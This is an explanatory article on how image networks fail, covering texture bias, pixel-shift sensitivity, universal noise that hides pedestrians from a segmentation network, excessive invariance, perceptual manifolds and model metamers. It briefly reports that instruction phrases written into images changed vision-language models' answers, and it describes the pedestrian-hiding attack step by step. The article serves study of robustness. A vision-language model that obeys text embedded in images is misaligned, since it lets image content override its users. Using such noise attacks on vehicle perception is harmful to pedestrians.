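shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network names the shape in 150 images, the texture in 450 and something else in 400, its shape bias is 150/600, or 25%. The score excludes the other 400 answers, so a network can have a high shape bias and still recognise few of the objects.

The test images have problems too. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines of the object it came from. The misleading texture also fills the background, and *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing it there raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on images with altered textures did. The 70–80% figure therefore probably overstates how much these networks prefer the texture of the object itself.

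*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks still relied mostly on texture in a test of this kind, while networks trained with guidance from language relied much more on shape. The test used small images from Tiny-ImageNet, so it is weak evidence about the largest current models. The result does suggest that the preference for texture depends on training and isn't built into every network.

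A pedestrian's outline usually stays recognisable, while their surface appearance varies with clothing. A detector that relied on the usual look of cloth and skin could give a low score to someone wearing an unusual material, even if that person were in full view.

### Shifts of a few pixels

Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss showed in 2018 that shifting an image slightly can drastically change a convolutional network's prediction, even though the network applies the same filters across the whole image. They attributed this to the steps in which the network shrinks its feature maps by keeping only some of the values.

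Suppose a filter produces 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the next step keeps every second value, starting with the first. The result is 0, 0, 0. If the image moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the same step gives 1, 1, 1, so a pattern that was absent from the result is now present. Real feature maps are rarely this regular, but fine detail can cause smaller changes of the same kind.

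Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, also react to small shifts. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) moved images left or right by 4 to 16 pixels and compared the answers. In one case, after a two-pixel shift, a model no longer confirmed that a picture showed two monarch butterflies. The table gives results for questions about natural photographs. Its last column covers a separate test that added short phrases such as "Answer 'No'" in red near the centre of the image.

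| Model | Single shifts that changed the answer | Images affected by at least one shift | Images affected by at least one phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 8% | 24% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 6% | 17% | 25% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4% | 11% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% | 13% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 41% |

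The larger Qwen model was steadier than the smaller one, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did no better under shifts than several small open models, so size alone evidently didn't solve the problem. The newer models that have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash may behave differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues also used cyclic shifts, in which the strip that leaves one side of the image reappears on the other, creating a small seam that a moving camera would not produce.

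*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested more realistic shifts, including crops that imitate a camera moving slightly. Several vision transformers lost accuracy under the worst shift within a small range. A network redesigned to reduce the sampling problem lost less accuracy.

Instability can also be a sign of error. In one of the open models, the answers that stayed the same under all the visual changes were right 88% of the time, compared with 79% for all answers. A car's camera captures slightly shifted views of a pedestrian many times a second, so a box that flickers between frames may be a reason to doubt the detection.

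### Unrelated objects in the scene

A pedestrian's bounding box can also depend on things elsewhere in the picture. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos cut an object out of one image, pasted it into another and moved it to different positions. Detectors sometimes missed the pasted object or changed its label as it moved. They could also miss or relabel objects that it didn't touch.

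Objects elsewhere in an image can affect what a network detects because each value in its later layers depends on a large part of the image. The surroundings often help because a vertical shape on a pavement is more likely to be a person than the same shape on a roof. But a network that has learned to use context may also respond to irrelevant context. For example, an elephant in a living room might cause a network to miss a chair, while a person would find the elephant odd and still see the chair.

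Context also affects vision-language models. According to *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025), their answers about an object depend on its position and surroundings, and the weakness lies mainly in the parts that process the image before the language model receives it. The red phrases in the table had a more extreme effect, changing GPT-4o's answer for 92% of images. However, a phrase that tells a model how to answer is closer to an instruction than to an unrelated object, so that figure is a poor guide to the effect of a pasted elephant.

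### Removing pedestrians from a network's output

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, applied small, coordinated changes to images of street scenes. They attacked FCN-8s, an early *segmentation* network, which assigns a class such as "road", "car" or "person" to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. They wanted a single noise pattern that would hide pedestrians in any image and leave the rest of the output unchanged. The pattern had to work on images it wasn't made for, because an attacker can't know in advance what the camera will see. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) adds that a camera delivering 20 frames a second leaves little time to compute a new pattern for each frame.

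Metzen and colleagues ran the network on 1,700 street photographs that contained pedestrians. In each output, they replaced every "person" pixel with the class of the nearest pixel that wasn't part of a person, and used the edited map as the target. A program then computed how each pixel of a noise pattern should change to bring the network's output closer to the target, averaged this over all the photographs, and moved every noise pixel one brightness level in the direction given by the average. It repeated this 60 times, keeping the noise within a limit ε.

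The table shows the effect on photographs that the program had not used. "Hidden" is the share of pixels labelled "person" before the attack that the network labelled as something else afterwards. "Preserved" is the share of the other pixels that kept the intended class.

| Limit ε, in brightness levels out of 255 | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 94% |
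| 5 | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 93% | 87% |

People notice noise with a limit of 10 only on closer inspection. The 92% is the share of pedestrian pixels hidden, so we can't tell from it how many people vanished completely. The remaining 8% could be fragments of many pedestrians or most of a few. The attack also disturbed about one background pixel in seven, and Metzen and colleagues thought that someone who looked closely at the output would probably become suspicious. Without any adjustment, the same noise hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels in a second collection of street images.

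The noise was harder to transfer to a different network. In a related experiment, noise designed to make FCN-8s output one fixed street scene, whatever the camera saw, ruined the output of a second network, PSPNet, but did not produce the chosen scene. An attacker who wanted to remove pedestrians from the output and leave everything else looking normal would probably need the car's own network or a close copy.

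The attacker would also need access to the image after the camera has recorded it. The program sets the noise at every pixel, including those showing sky and distant buildings, and that noise must reach the network nearly intact. A poster at a crossing can't achieve this, because it covers only part of the view, its size in the image changes as the car approaches, and the lens, the light and the camera's processing all alter its colours. Metzen and colleagues say that their method doesn't directly allow an attack in the physical world.

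Someone who had already broken into a car's camera feed could replace the pictures with a recording of an empty road, or perhaps interfere with the brakes directly, so they wouldn't need to add subtle noise to the images. An attacker outside the car has to change something in front of the lens, such as a printed pattern on a shirt.

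## Why networks disregard differences people see

Adding noise to an image made FCN-8s miss pedestrians, although the street looked the same to people. Networks also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same output for two images that people would label differently. A network inevitably loses some information because its output has far fewer numbers than its input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes turns them into 1,000 scores. The loss becomes a problem when it includes something people use to tell the classes apart.

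### Pre-images

Jacobsen and colleagues define the pre-image of an image x as the set of all inputs that give the same result as x. They define it at three points in a network: the activations of layer i, Fᵢ(x); the output scores for all classes, F(x); and the final decision, D(x), which is the class with the highest score.

- (i) The *layer pre-image* is the set of all x* with Fᵢ(x*) = Fᵢ(x).
- (ii) The *score pre-image* is the set of all x* with F(x*) = F(x).
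- (iii) The *decision pre-image* is the set of all x* with D(x*) = D(x).

Each set contains the one before it. If two images produce the same activations at layer i, every later calculation is also the same, so their scores match, and matching scores lead to the same decision. The reverse is not always true, since a detector can score one person at 0.6 and another at 0.9 and output "person" for both. The paper gives the relation as (i) ⊂ (ii) ⊃ (iii), but it should be (i) ⊂ (ii) ⊂ (iii).

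A two-pixel image shows how different inputs can become identical to a network. Suppose the first layer computes only the sum of the two brightness values, a + b. The image (0.2, 0.8) is dark on the left and bright on the right, and (0.8, 0.2) is the reverse. Both give a sum of 1, so no later layer can distinguish them. Every image on the line a + b = 1 gives the same sum, and together these images form the layer pre-image of both examples. If the network outputs "bright" whenever the sum exceeds 0.9, the decision pre-image is the larger set of all images above the line a + b = 0.9. Real networks lose information in similar steps, for example when they keep only some of the values in a feature map or replace all negative values with zero.

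If a score is the sum of two pixels, the image can change in one direction without changing the score. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that an image with d values can typically change in d − 1 directions while a smooth score stays constant. For an image with 150,528 values, that is 150,527 directions. A network's large pre-image, the set of images that produce the same output, is a fault only if it includes pictures that people would label differently. People's answers have enormous pre-images too, since countless different pictures show a person on a crossing.

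### Swapping the part a classifier doesn't use

An ordinary network discards information at each layer, which makes it hard to find out what it has ignored. To avoid this problem, Jacobsen and colleagues built an *invertible* network, in which every layer can be run in reverse to recover the original image exactly from the output. The output has as many numbers as the input. The network was about as accurate as two ordinary networks, VGG19 and ResNet-18. Its first guess was wrong for 29.5% of ImageNet test photographs, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18.

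The classifier uses only 1,000 of the output numbers, one score for each class. Call these z_s and the remaining, unused numbers z_n. Jacobsen and colleagues then made new images as follows:

1. Run image A through the network and keep its scores, z_s(A).
2. Run image B through the network and keep its unused numbers, z_n(B).
3. Join z_s(A) and z_n(B) into one output.
4. Run the network backwards on this output to get a new image.

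The new image has exactly the same 1,000 scores as A, because step 3 copied them. To people, it looks like B, sometimes with coloured blotches, because nearly everything visible was in the numbers that the classifier didn't use. If a pedestrian detector behaved the same way, someone could combine the scores from a picture of a woman on a crossing with the unused numbers from a picture of the empty crossing. The new picture would look like the empty crossing but get the same scores as the picture of the woman.

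An invertible network might be a special case because it has to store every detail of an image, so Jacobsen and colleagues also tested ResNet-152, an ordinary network. They adjusted one image's pixels in 3,000 small steps to bring the network's 1,000 scores for it closer to those for another image, with no limit on how far the pixels could change. The scores ended up nearly the same, but the picture still looked like the first image.

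This check could be showing only that the network is sensitive to some changes, which was already known. The search starts from B and alters it until the scores change, much like the attacks that made AlexNet classify other images as ostriches. Tracking the scores throughout the change from A to B would help show whether the network disregards that change.

Balasubramanian and colleagues did this with ordinary networks. Their program starts from one photograph and moves towards another, removing from each step the part that would alter the network's confidence in the first photograph's class. If Δ is the difference between the target and the current image, and g is the gradient, the direction of the step is

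Δ − (g·Δ / |g|²) g

In the two-pixel example, g is (1, 1). We start at (0.2, 0.8) and move towards (0.8, 0.4). The difference is (0.6, −0.4), which would raise the sum by 0.2. The formula subtracts 0.1 from each part and leaves (0.5, −0.5), so we arrive at (0.7, 0.3). This is close to the target, and the sum is still 1. In a real network the gradient changes from place to place, so the program takes many small steps and adds slight corrections to keep the confidence high.

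In one example, the program turned a photograph of a goose into an image that people would call a Scottish terrier, but a standard ResNet-50 remained highly confident that it showed a goose. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated this with about 1,000 starting photographs and five targets for each. The final images differed from their targets by about two brightness levels out of 256. Across blends of each starting photograph with its final image, the network's confidence in the starting class averaged 96%.

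ResNet-50 keeps answering "goose" along an unbroken path of images from a goose to a terrier, so its mistakes are not limited to isolated images close to terriers. By contrast, when an ordinary attack alters a terrier just enough for the network to call it a goose, the network's confidence in "goose" typically drops almost to zero somewhere between the altered image and a real photograph of a goose.

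### The two-spheres test

No exact rule gives the right label for a photograph, so it's hard to say precisely what information a network should have used. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial task that has such a rule. Each point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, and its correct label depends only on its distance from that centre.

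Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible network to classify points by which of two 100-dimensional spheres they lay on, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 10. After training on 500,000 points, it classified another 100,000 without error. But by changing only the output numbers not used for classification, the researchers could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer.

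They explain how this can happen with a simpler classifier that ignores the last coordinate. It computes

r = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₉₉²)

and answers "outer" if r is more than 5.5, halfway between the two radii. For a point on the inner sphere, r is never more than 1. On the outer sphere, a single coordinate typically has a size of about 10/√100 = 1, so leaving it out barely matters, and r is about √(100 − 1) = 9.95. The classifier would get an outer point wrong only if its last coordinate were larger than about 8.35, which practically never happens by chance.

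An attacker can cause this error by taking a point on the inner sphere, keeping its first 99 coordinates and raising the last one to about 9.95. This moves the point to the outer sphere, at distance 10 from the centre, but r is still at most 1, so the classifier still labels it "inner". Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that a classifier of this kind can score perfectly on random points, and that its accuracy falls to chance when the inner points are moved this way. They also cite Gilmer and colleagues, who found that networks can learn to ignore up to 60% of the coordinates and remain almost perfectly accurate.

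A pedestrian detector could have a similar gap. It might do very well on a large set of street scenes without using any evidence of depth, because nearly every upright human figure in those scenes is a real person. A flat projected figure would correspond to the point with an extreme last coordinate.

### Why training stops at enough evidence

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, *cross-entropy*. Its value for each training image, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. If one cue, such as a pair of legs, is enough to reach 0.99, learning to use the head and shoulders as well can lower the loss by at most 0.01, so training does little to make the network use them.

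The argument has a more exact form in terms of *mutual information*. I(y; z) is the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y, measured here in bits. An invertible network loses nothing, so the used and unused numbers together contain all the information that the image x has about the label:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Counting the unused numbers first gives the same total:

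I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

The vertical bar means "once we already know", so I(y; z_n | z_s) is the information about y that the unused numbers add once we already know the scores.

Suppose half of the training images show a person, so the label carries one bit. Suppose also that legs determine the scores, z_s, that heads and shoulders determine the unused numbers, z_n, and that either is enough to identify a person in every training image. Then I(y; z_s) is 1 and I(y; z_n | z_s) is 0. The scores are already perfect, and cross-entropy can't improve them. But I(y; z_n) is also 1, so the unused numbers contain all the information in the label too. If a parked car later hides a pedestrian's legs, the scores fail even though the head and shoulders are visible.

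Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, and it misclassified 0.39% of test images. A second classifier, which received only the values the network did not use in its own classification, misclassified 0.34%.

### A loss that empties the unused part

The second equation also suggests a remedy. The total, I(y; x), is fixed by the images, so reducing I(y; z_n) must increase I(y; z_s | z_n). Jacobsen and colleagues therefore added a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the unused numbers. For each image, the main part of their loss is

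L = −log p_s + log p_n

Here p_s is the probability the main classifier assigns to the correct label, and p_n is the probability the second classifier assigns to it. Training adjusts the second classifier to make L larger, so that it finds any trace of the label in the unused numbers. At the same time, training adjusts the network to make L smaller by improving the scores and removing those traces. A further term encourages the used and unused numbers to be statistically independent.

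With this loss, swapping the unused numbers between two digits changed the handwriting style but no longer changed which digit people would see. The error on ordinary test images stayed about the same, at 0.38%. The second classifier's error rose from 0.34% to 27.7%.

Jacobsen and colleagues also tested the loss on digits with a planted shortcut. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge of each training image revealed the digit, but the test images lacked this pixel. In the other, each digit had its own background texture in the training images, but the test images had random textures. The table shows how often each network was wrong on the altered test images. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

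| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

While the shortcuts were in place, all the networks had error rates below 1%. Removing one pixel made the cross-entropy networks misclassify most images, although every digit was still easy to read. The new loss lowered the error by about 22 and 14 percentage points when the two invertible networks are compared, which is the fair comparison. Jacobsen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 38%, but that figure compares their network with the ResNet. Even with the new loss, the network misread more than half of the digits with shuffled textures.

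They also prove that, under three assumptions, the scores keep all the label information that remains in altered images:

- After training, the unused numbers contain no information about the label.
- Altering the images doesn't put any such information back.
- The used and unused numbers don't reveal more in combination than they do separately.

The digit network didn't meet the first assumption, because the second classifier could still identify the digit about 72% of the time. The third would fail if, for example, z_s and z_n each looked random on their own but matched only when a person was present. The method also needs an invertible network, and Jacobsen and colleagues tested the new loss only on digits. Their results are therefore good evidence that the training objective contributes to excessive invariance, but weak evidence that a car maker could fix a detector this way.

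### The size of the region for one class

A goose that can turn into a terrier without the network reacting suggests that the set of images a network calls "goose" is very large. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure such sets. For a class c, they consider every possible image to which the network gives that class with a probability above 0.9:

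{x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

D is the number of values in an image, and each value lies between 0 and 1. This set is called the network's *perceptual manifold* for the class, and it is the part of the decision pre-image where the network's confidence is high.

To collect samples from the set, they start with an image of pure random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of, say, "cat". They stop when it passes 0.9. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in, using the *participation ratio*:

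d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If three directions have variances of 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because most of the spread is in one direction. If they are 1, 0 and 0, it is 1.

The table compares samples from several networks with natural photographs of the same kinds of things. CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a written description.

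| Model and images | Values per image | Participation ratio, model's samples | Participation ratio, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

"Robust" here means robust accuracy, the share of test photographs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Samples from the standard networks and from CLIP look like noise to people. CLIP's samples for "a photo of a bedroom" had about the same participation ratio as its samples for a string of random letters.

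### How a region that fills the space comes close to everything

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the excessive invariance seen in these enormous regions also makes networks excessively sensitive, so that tiny changes can fool them. They reason that if the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog must be close to some part of it, and a small change is enough to move the picture into that region.

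They illustrate the idea with a filled ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that has d dimensions and a random centre in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The formula has two parts because the ellipsoid has no thickness in D − d of the directions. In each of those directions, the distance depends on two random numbers between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. In the other d directions, the random image lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid extends a distance R towards it.

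Salvatore and colleagues draw the radii at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. For D = 3,072, the formula then gives these distances:

| Dimensions of the ellipsoid, d | First part | Second part | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | 0 | 510 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 470 | 0 | 470 | 21.7 |
| 1,500 | 262 | 0 | 262 | 16.2 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 11 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 3.3 |

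The paper's text gives a squared distance of about 50 for the full 3,072 dimensions, but the formula and the stated radii give 11. The distance drops steeply with either figure. Two random images are about 22.6 apart, a squared distance of about 510, so a random image is much closer to an ellipsoid that extends in every direction than to another random image.

The smallest distance in the table is still too large for a standard attack. Changing all 3,072 values by the permitted 8/255 moves an image by only 1.74, about half that distance. Real networks are easier to fool than the ellipsoid suggests. Salvatore and colleagues measured squared distances close to zero for the standard networks with the largest regions. They also found that the distance is slightly shorter from photographs than from noise, so the result doesn't depend on starting from noise.

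### Is the comparison with people fair?

Salvatore and colleagues collected the two sets of images behind the figures of 3,060 and 10 in different ways. For the network, they searched all possible images for anything it would classify as a cat, while for people they used photographs of cats. But people would also recognize cats in many images that nobody has photographed. If we change each pixel of a cat photograph by one brightness level, up or down at random, people will still see a cat. Small changes in any of the 3,072 directions therefore stay within the human region, so it also has 3,072 dimensions in the ordinary geometric sense.

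Such faint noise barely changes the participation ratio, because the ratio gives more weight to directions with more variance. Stronger changes would affect it. Suppose a cat fills half of each picture and random noise with the same total variance fills the other half. The participation ratio would rise from 10 to about 40, and people would probably still see the cat. That is still far below 3,060, so this example only partly closes the gap.

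The choice of starting images affects the network's figure even more. Pure noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is already about 3,072. If the network's "cat" region is close to every noise image, each sample is only a slightly changed noise image, and together the samples keep nearly all the variety of the noise. Starting from images of a single random colour, which vary in only three ways, could give a far lower figure for the same network. The 3,060 is therefore good evidence that almost any noise image is close to an image the network classifies as "cat", but it doesn't measure the whole region.

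A region with a high dimension doesn't necessarily have a large volume. A cube with sides of 0.9 inside the space of CIFAR-10 images has all 3,072 dimensions, but it fills only 0.9³⁰⁷², or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹, of the space. The regions where a network gives each of the ten classes a probability above 0.9 can't all fill most of the space, because they can't overlap. The "exponential" in the paper's title depends on volume growing with dimension, which the participation ratio can't confirm because shrinking a region evenly doesn't change the ratio.

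The dimension of the photographs is uncertain too. In an earlier paper, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) estimated it for single classes of CIFAR-10 and got 98, 260 or 4.5, depending on the measure. All three are far below 3,072, but the highest is about the same as the figure for the most robust networks.

### What 18 networks can show about the cause

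The main evidence for a link between large regions and sensitivity comes from 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Salvatore and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, and that their regions were farther from random images. For example, in a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and people can recognise the animals in some of them. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000, and all the samples looked like noise.

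This is a correlation, and nobody trained the networks to have smaller regions. Training on attacked images could have made the networks more robust and separately shrunk their regions. A better test would shrink the regions directly and then measure robust accuracy.

The fixed threshold of 0.9 may also exaggerate the pattern. Standard networks often give the correct class a probability of 95% or more, but the robust ones typically give only 60–70%, even for photographs they classify correctly. For a robust network, the threshold therefore excludes many ordinary photographs of cats, and part of the fall in dimension may reflect lower confidence. The problem is more obvious with CLIP. Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity score of 0.6, but real photographs usually score about 0.3 against a simple description, so CLIP's "cat" region, as they define it, leaves out typical photographs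 of cats.

Fort and colleagues cut random flat slices through the space of images and measured how many dimensions a slice needed to reliably meet the region for a class. They also found regions of more than 3,000 dimensions, but the networks with larger regions handled random noise and other common image damage better. The two papers' results don't strictly contradict each other, because random damage is a different test from a deliberate attack, but they rule out a simple rule that smaller regions make a network more reliable.

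Balasubramanian and colleagues blended a starting photograph with two of the disguised images that their program had made from it. Across these blends, a standard ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 56% in the starting class, compared with 83% for a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images. By this measure, robust training made the network more invariant, which fits a trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues found in digit classifiers. For DeiT-S, a vision transformer, the average instead fell from 68% to 59% with robust training, though the robust version was also less confident about the original photographs.

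A fairer comparison would use the same images for the network and people. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (2023) describes a way to sample a network's outputs over all possible images, which comes closer to measuring volume than the participation ratio does. *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (2023) adds human labels to samples drawn from the model to estimate how often people agree with its answers. The method works less well when people disagree about what an image shows.

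## Measuring how far human and model invariances differ

Researchers compare people and networks on the same images in several ways. Some make images that a network cannot tell apart and ask people what they see. Others make images that two networks classify differently and ask people which network is right. A third group takes existing images and checks whether people and networks get the same ones wrong.

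### Images that match inside a network

A *model metamer* is an image made to produce the same activations in a network as another image, though people may see the two as different. The name comes from research on colour, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used this procedure:

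1. Run a photograph x through a network and record the activations Fᵢ(x) at stage i.
2. Start a second image, x′, as random noise.
3. Change the pixels of x′ in small steps to reduce the difference between its activations and those of x, while the network's weights stay fixed.
4. Accept x′ only if its activations match those of x far better than two random training images match each other, and the network gives both the same class.
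5. Show x′ to people and ask them to pick one of 16 categories.

The difference in step 3 is a distance divided by the size of the original activations:

‖Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)‖ / ‖Fᵢ(x)‖

If a stage had two units with activations (3, 4) for the photograph and (3, 3) for the new image, the relative difference would be 1/5 = 0.2. When this difference is close to zero, the two images produce nearly the same activations at that stage, so they also nearly match at all later stages.

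If a network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise every metamer as the original object. The test is lenient because people only have to name the right category, however many differences from the photograph they notice.

For ten standard networks, people recognised metamers from later stages less accurately than those from earlier stages. Metamers from early stages often looked much like the original photograph. At the latest stages, many looked like noise and people's accuracy was close to chance (1 in 16, or about 6%), but the networks still classified them as reliably as the photographs. People's accuracy also fell for the five networks trained on larger datasets than the others. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave the same result with sounds.

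Late stages leave a lot of room for such images. Just as a single score leaves d − 1 directions free, a layer that responds to r independent directions of change leaves the other d − r free (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*). The last stage of ResNet-50 before the class scores has 2,048 values, so at least 148,480 of the 150,528 directions are free.

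Feather and colleagues tested several possible causes by changing how they trained or built the networks.

| Change to the network | Effect on how well people recognised its metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Better at some middle stages, still near chance at the end |
| Training on images with altered textures | No improvement |
| Training on images with random noise | Much less benefit than training on attacked images |
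| Training on attacked images | Clearly better, but still worse than photographs at late stages |

The second row is surprising because those networks, like people, rely more on shape and less on texture. A preference for texture therefore doesn't explain the mismatch.

Training on attacked images made networks' metamers easier for people to recognise, but robustness itself may not be the reason. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisable metamers was 0.73, mostly because the networks trained on attacked images scored higher on both. Among 25 networks all trained this way, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two other networks were about equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one much better. The better-recognised network filtered its feature maps before shrinking them, which reduces the sampling problem that makes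 networks react to small shifts.

How well people recognised a network's metamers closely matched how well other networks did. When people could not name an image, other networks usually couldn't either. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network rather than required by the task of recognising objects. Pedestrian detectors from two makers may well have different blind spots, even if they score the same on a standard test.

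Starting from noise probably makes the metamers look noisier than most images in the pre-image. Feather and colleagues tried other search methods, and recognition stayed poor. When they added a preference for smooth images, people recognised more of the metamers, but still fewer than for the network trained on attacked images. A single unrecognisable metamer is enough to show that a network ignores something people use, so the main result holds whatever the starting point. But because the search started from noise, the accuracy figures don't measure what share of the pre-image people would recognise.

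### The most different images a unit treats alike

A metamer has to match every activation at a stage, and the search has no reason to move further from the photograph once it does. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, developed a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze that looks for the most extreme images instead. It takes one unit, such as the one that computes the score for "cup", and a reference image x* that activates it strongly. If aₖ(x) stands for the activations at an earlier stage k, and u(x) for the activation of the chosen unit, the method tries to do two things at once:

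- stretch: make ‖aₖ(x) − aₖ(x*)‖ as large as possible
- squeeze: make |u(x) − u(x*)| as small as possible

These goals conflict, so there is usually no single best image. Suppose image P is at distance 100 and changes the unit by 2, Q is at 80 and changes it by 3, and R is at 150 and changes it by 5. P is farther away than Q and changes the unit less, while R is farther away than P but changes the unit more, so the program ranks P and R above Q. It then produces new candidates by adjusting 4,096 numbers that an image generator turns into pictures. The method needs only the activations, so neuroscientists could in principle use it on brain cells.

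Tausani and colleagues first applied the method to 77 units of a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images, and stretched stage 0, the pixels. The resulting images were at an average distance of 271 from their references. The largest possible distance, between an all-black and an all-white image, is 388. Rotating, shifting or resizing the reference changed the pixels less, yet the strongest of these changes affected the unit's activation more. The stretched images still lowered the activation by 34% on average. Tausani and colleagues call this drop minor, but it means that the unit responds similarly, not identically, to a stretched image and its reference.

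Stretching the pixels mainly altered the images' brightness and contrast, stretching a middle stage altered their texture and colour, and stretching a deep stage altered the object's pose or produced several copies of it.

Twenty-five people then sorted such images, made from natural photographs, into 12 categories. They did better with images from the robust network than with those from a standard one, whichever stage the method had stretched. The advantage shrank with depth, because stretching deeper stages made the robust network's images harder to recognise and the standard network's easier. The images that most strongly activated the robust network's units were about as recognisable as photographs, so a test with those alone would not have revealed the problem.

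The generator was trained on natural images and rarely produces anything like noise, so both networks may look more human-like here than they would in a search over all possible images.

### Images that split two networks

Many late-stage metamers show nothing people can name, so they don't count as invariance-based adversarial examples under the stricter definition by Tramèr and colleagues, which excludes images with the "garbage" label. They are also a slightly unfair test, because a network that must choose among 1,000 classes has no "none of these" option. A *controversial stimulus*, an image made so that two models confidently assign it conflicting labels, can avoid both problems. People can then say which label they prefer.

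Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 such images. They used four classifiers (ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L and ViT-B) that had all trained on images attacked with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. For each image they chose two classifiers, f and g, and two classes, A and B, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the 130 numbers that control an image generator to minimise

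L = −log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

Here f(A | x) is the probability the first classifier gives A, and g(B | x) is the probability the second gives B. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is about 0.33. With 0.99 and 0.1, it is about 2.3, so the program can't achieve a low loss by raising only one of the probabilities. The generator was trained on photographs, and all the images contain object-like forms, although some are hard to describe.

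Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, choosing between the two classes without a time limit. Ten people judged each image. The table shows how often different predictors matched an individual's choice.

| Predictor | Images | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | made to split it from another classifier | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | same | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | same | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | same | 48.6% |
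| Majority of the other nine people | same | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same four classifiers | made with two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 robust classifiers not used to make images | all | 67.3% on average |
| One other person | all | 81.3% on average |

The experiment's design produces part of the gap between about 50% and about 86%. When f labels an image "lion" and g labels it "race car", each person's choice matches exactly one of them, so the two must average 50%. The average across all four classifiers must also be 50%, as it is in the table (50.0%), so they could not all have scored well, however human-like they were.

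One classifier could have clearly beaten the others in this test. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, with realistic variation between individuals, and that classifier matched 85.5–87.9% of the choices. The other three would then have averaged about 38%. In the real data, people sided with a given classifier in each pair 42.1–57.9% of the time, and none of these splits differed significantly from even. Which classifier people agreed with depended on the image, even when all ten people gave the same answer.

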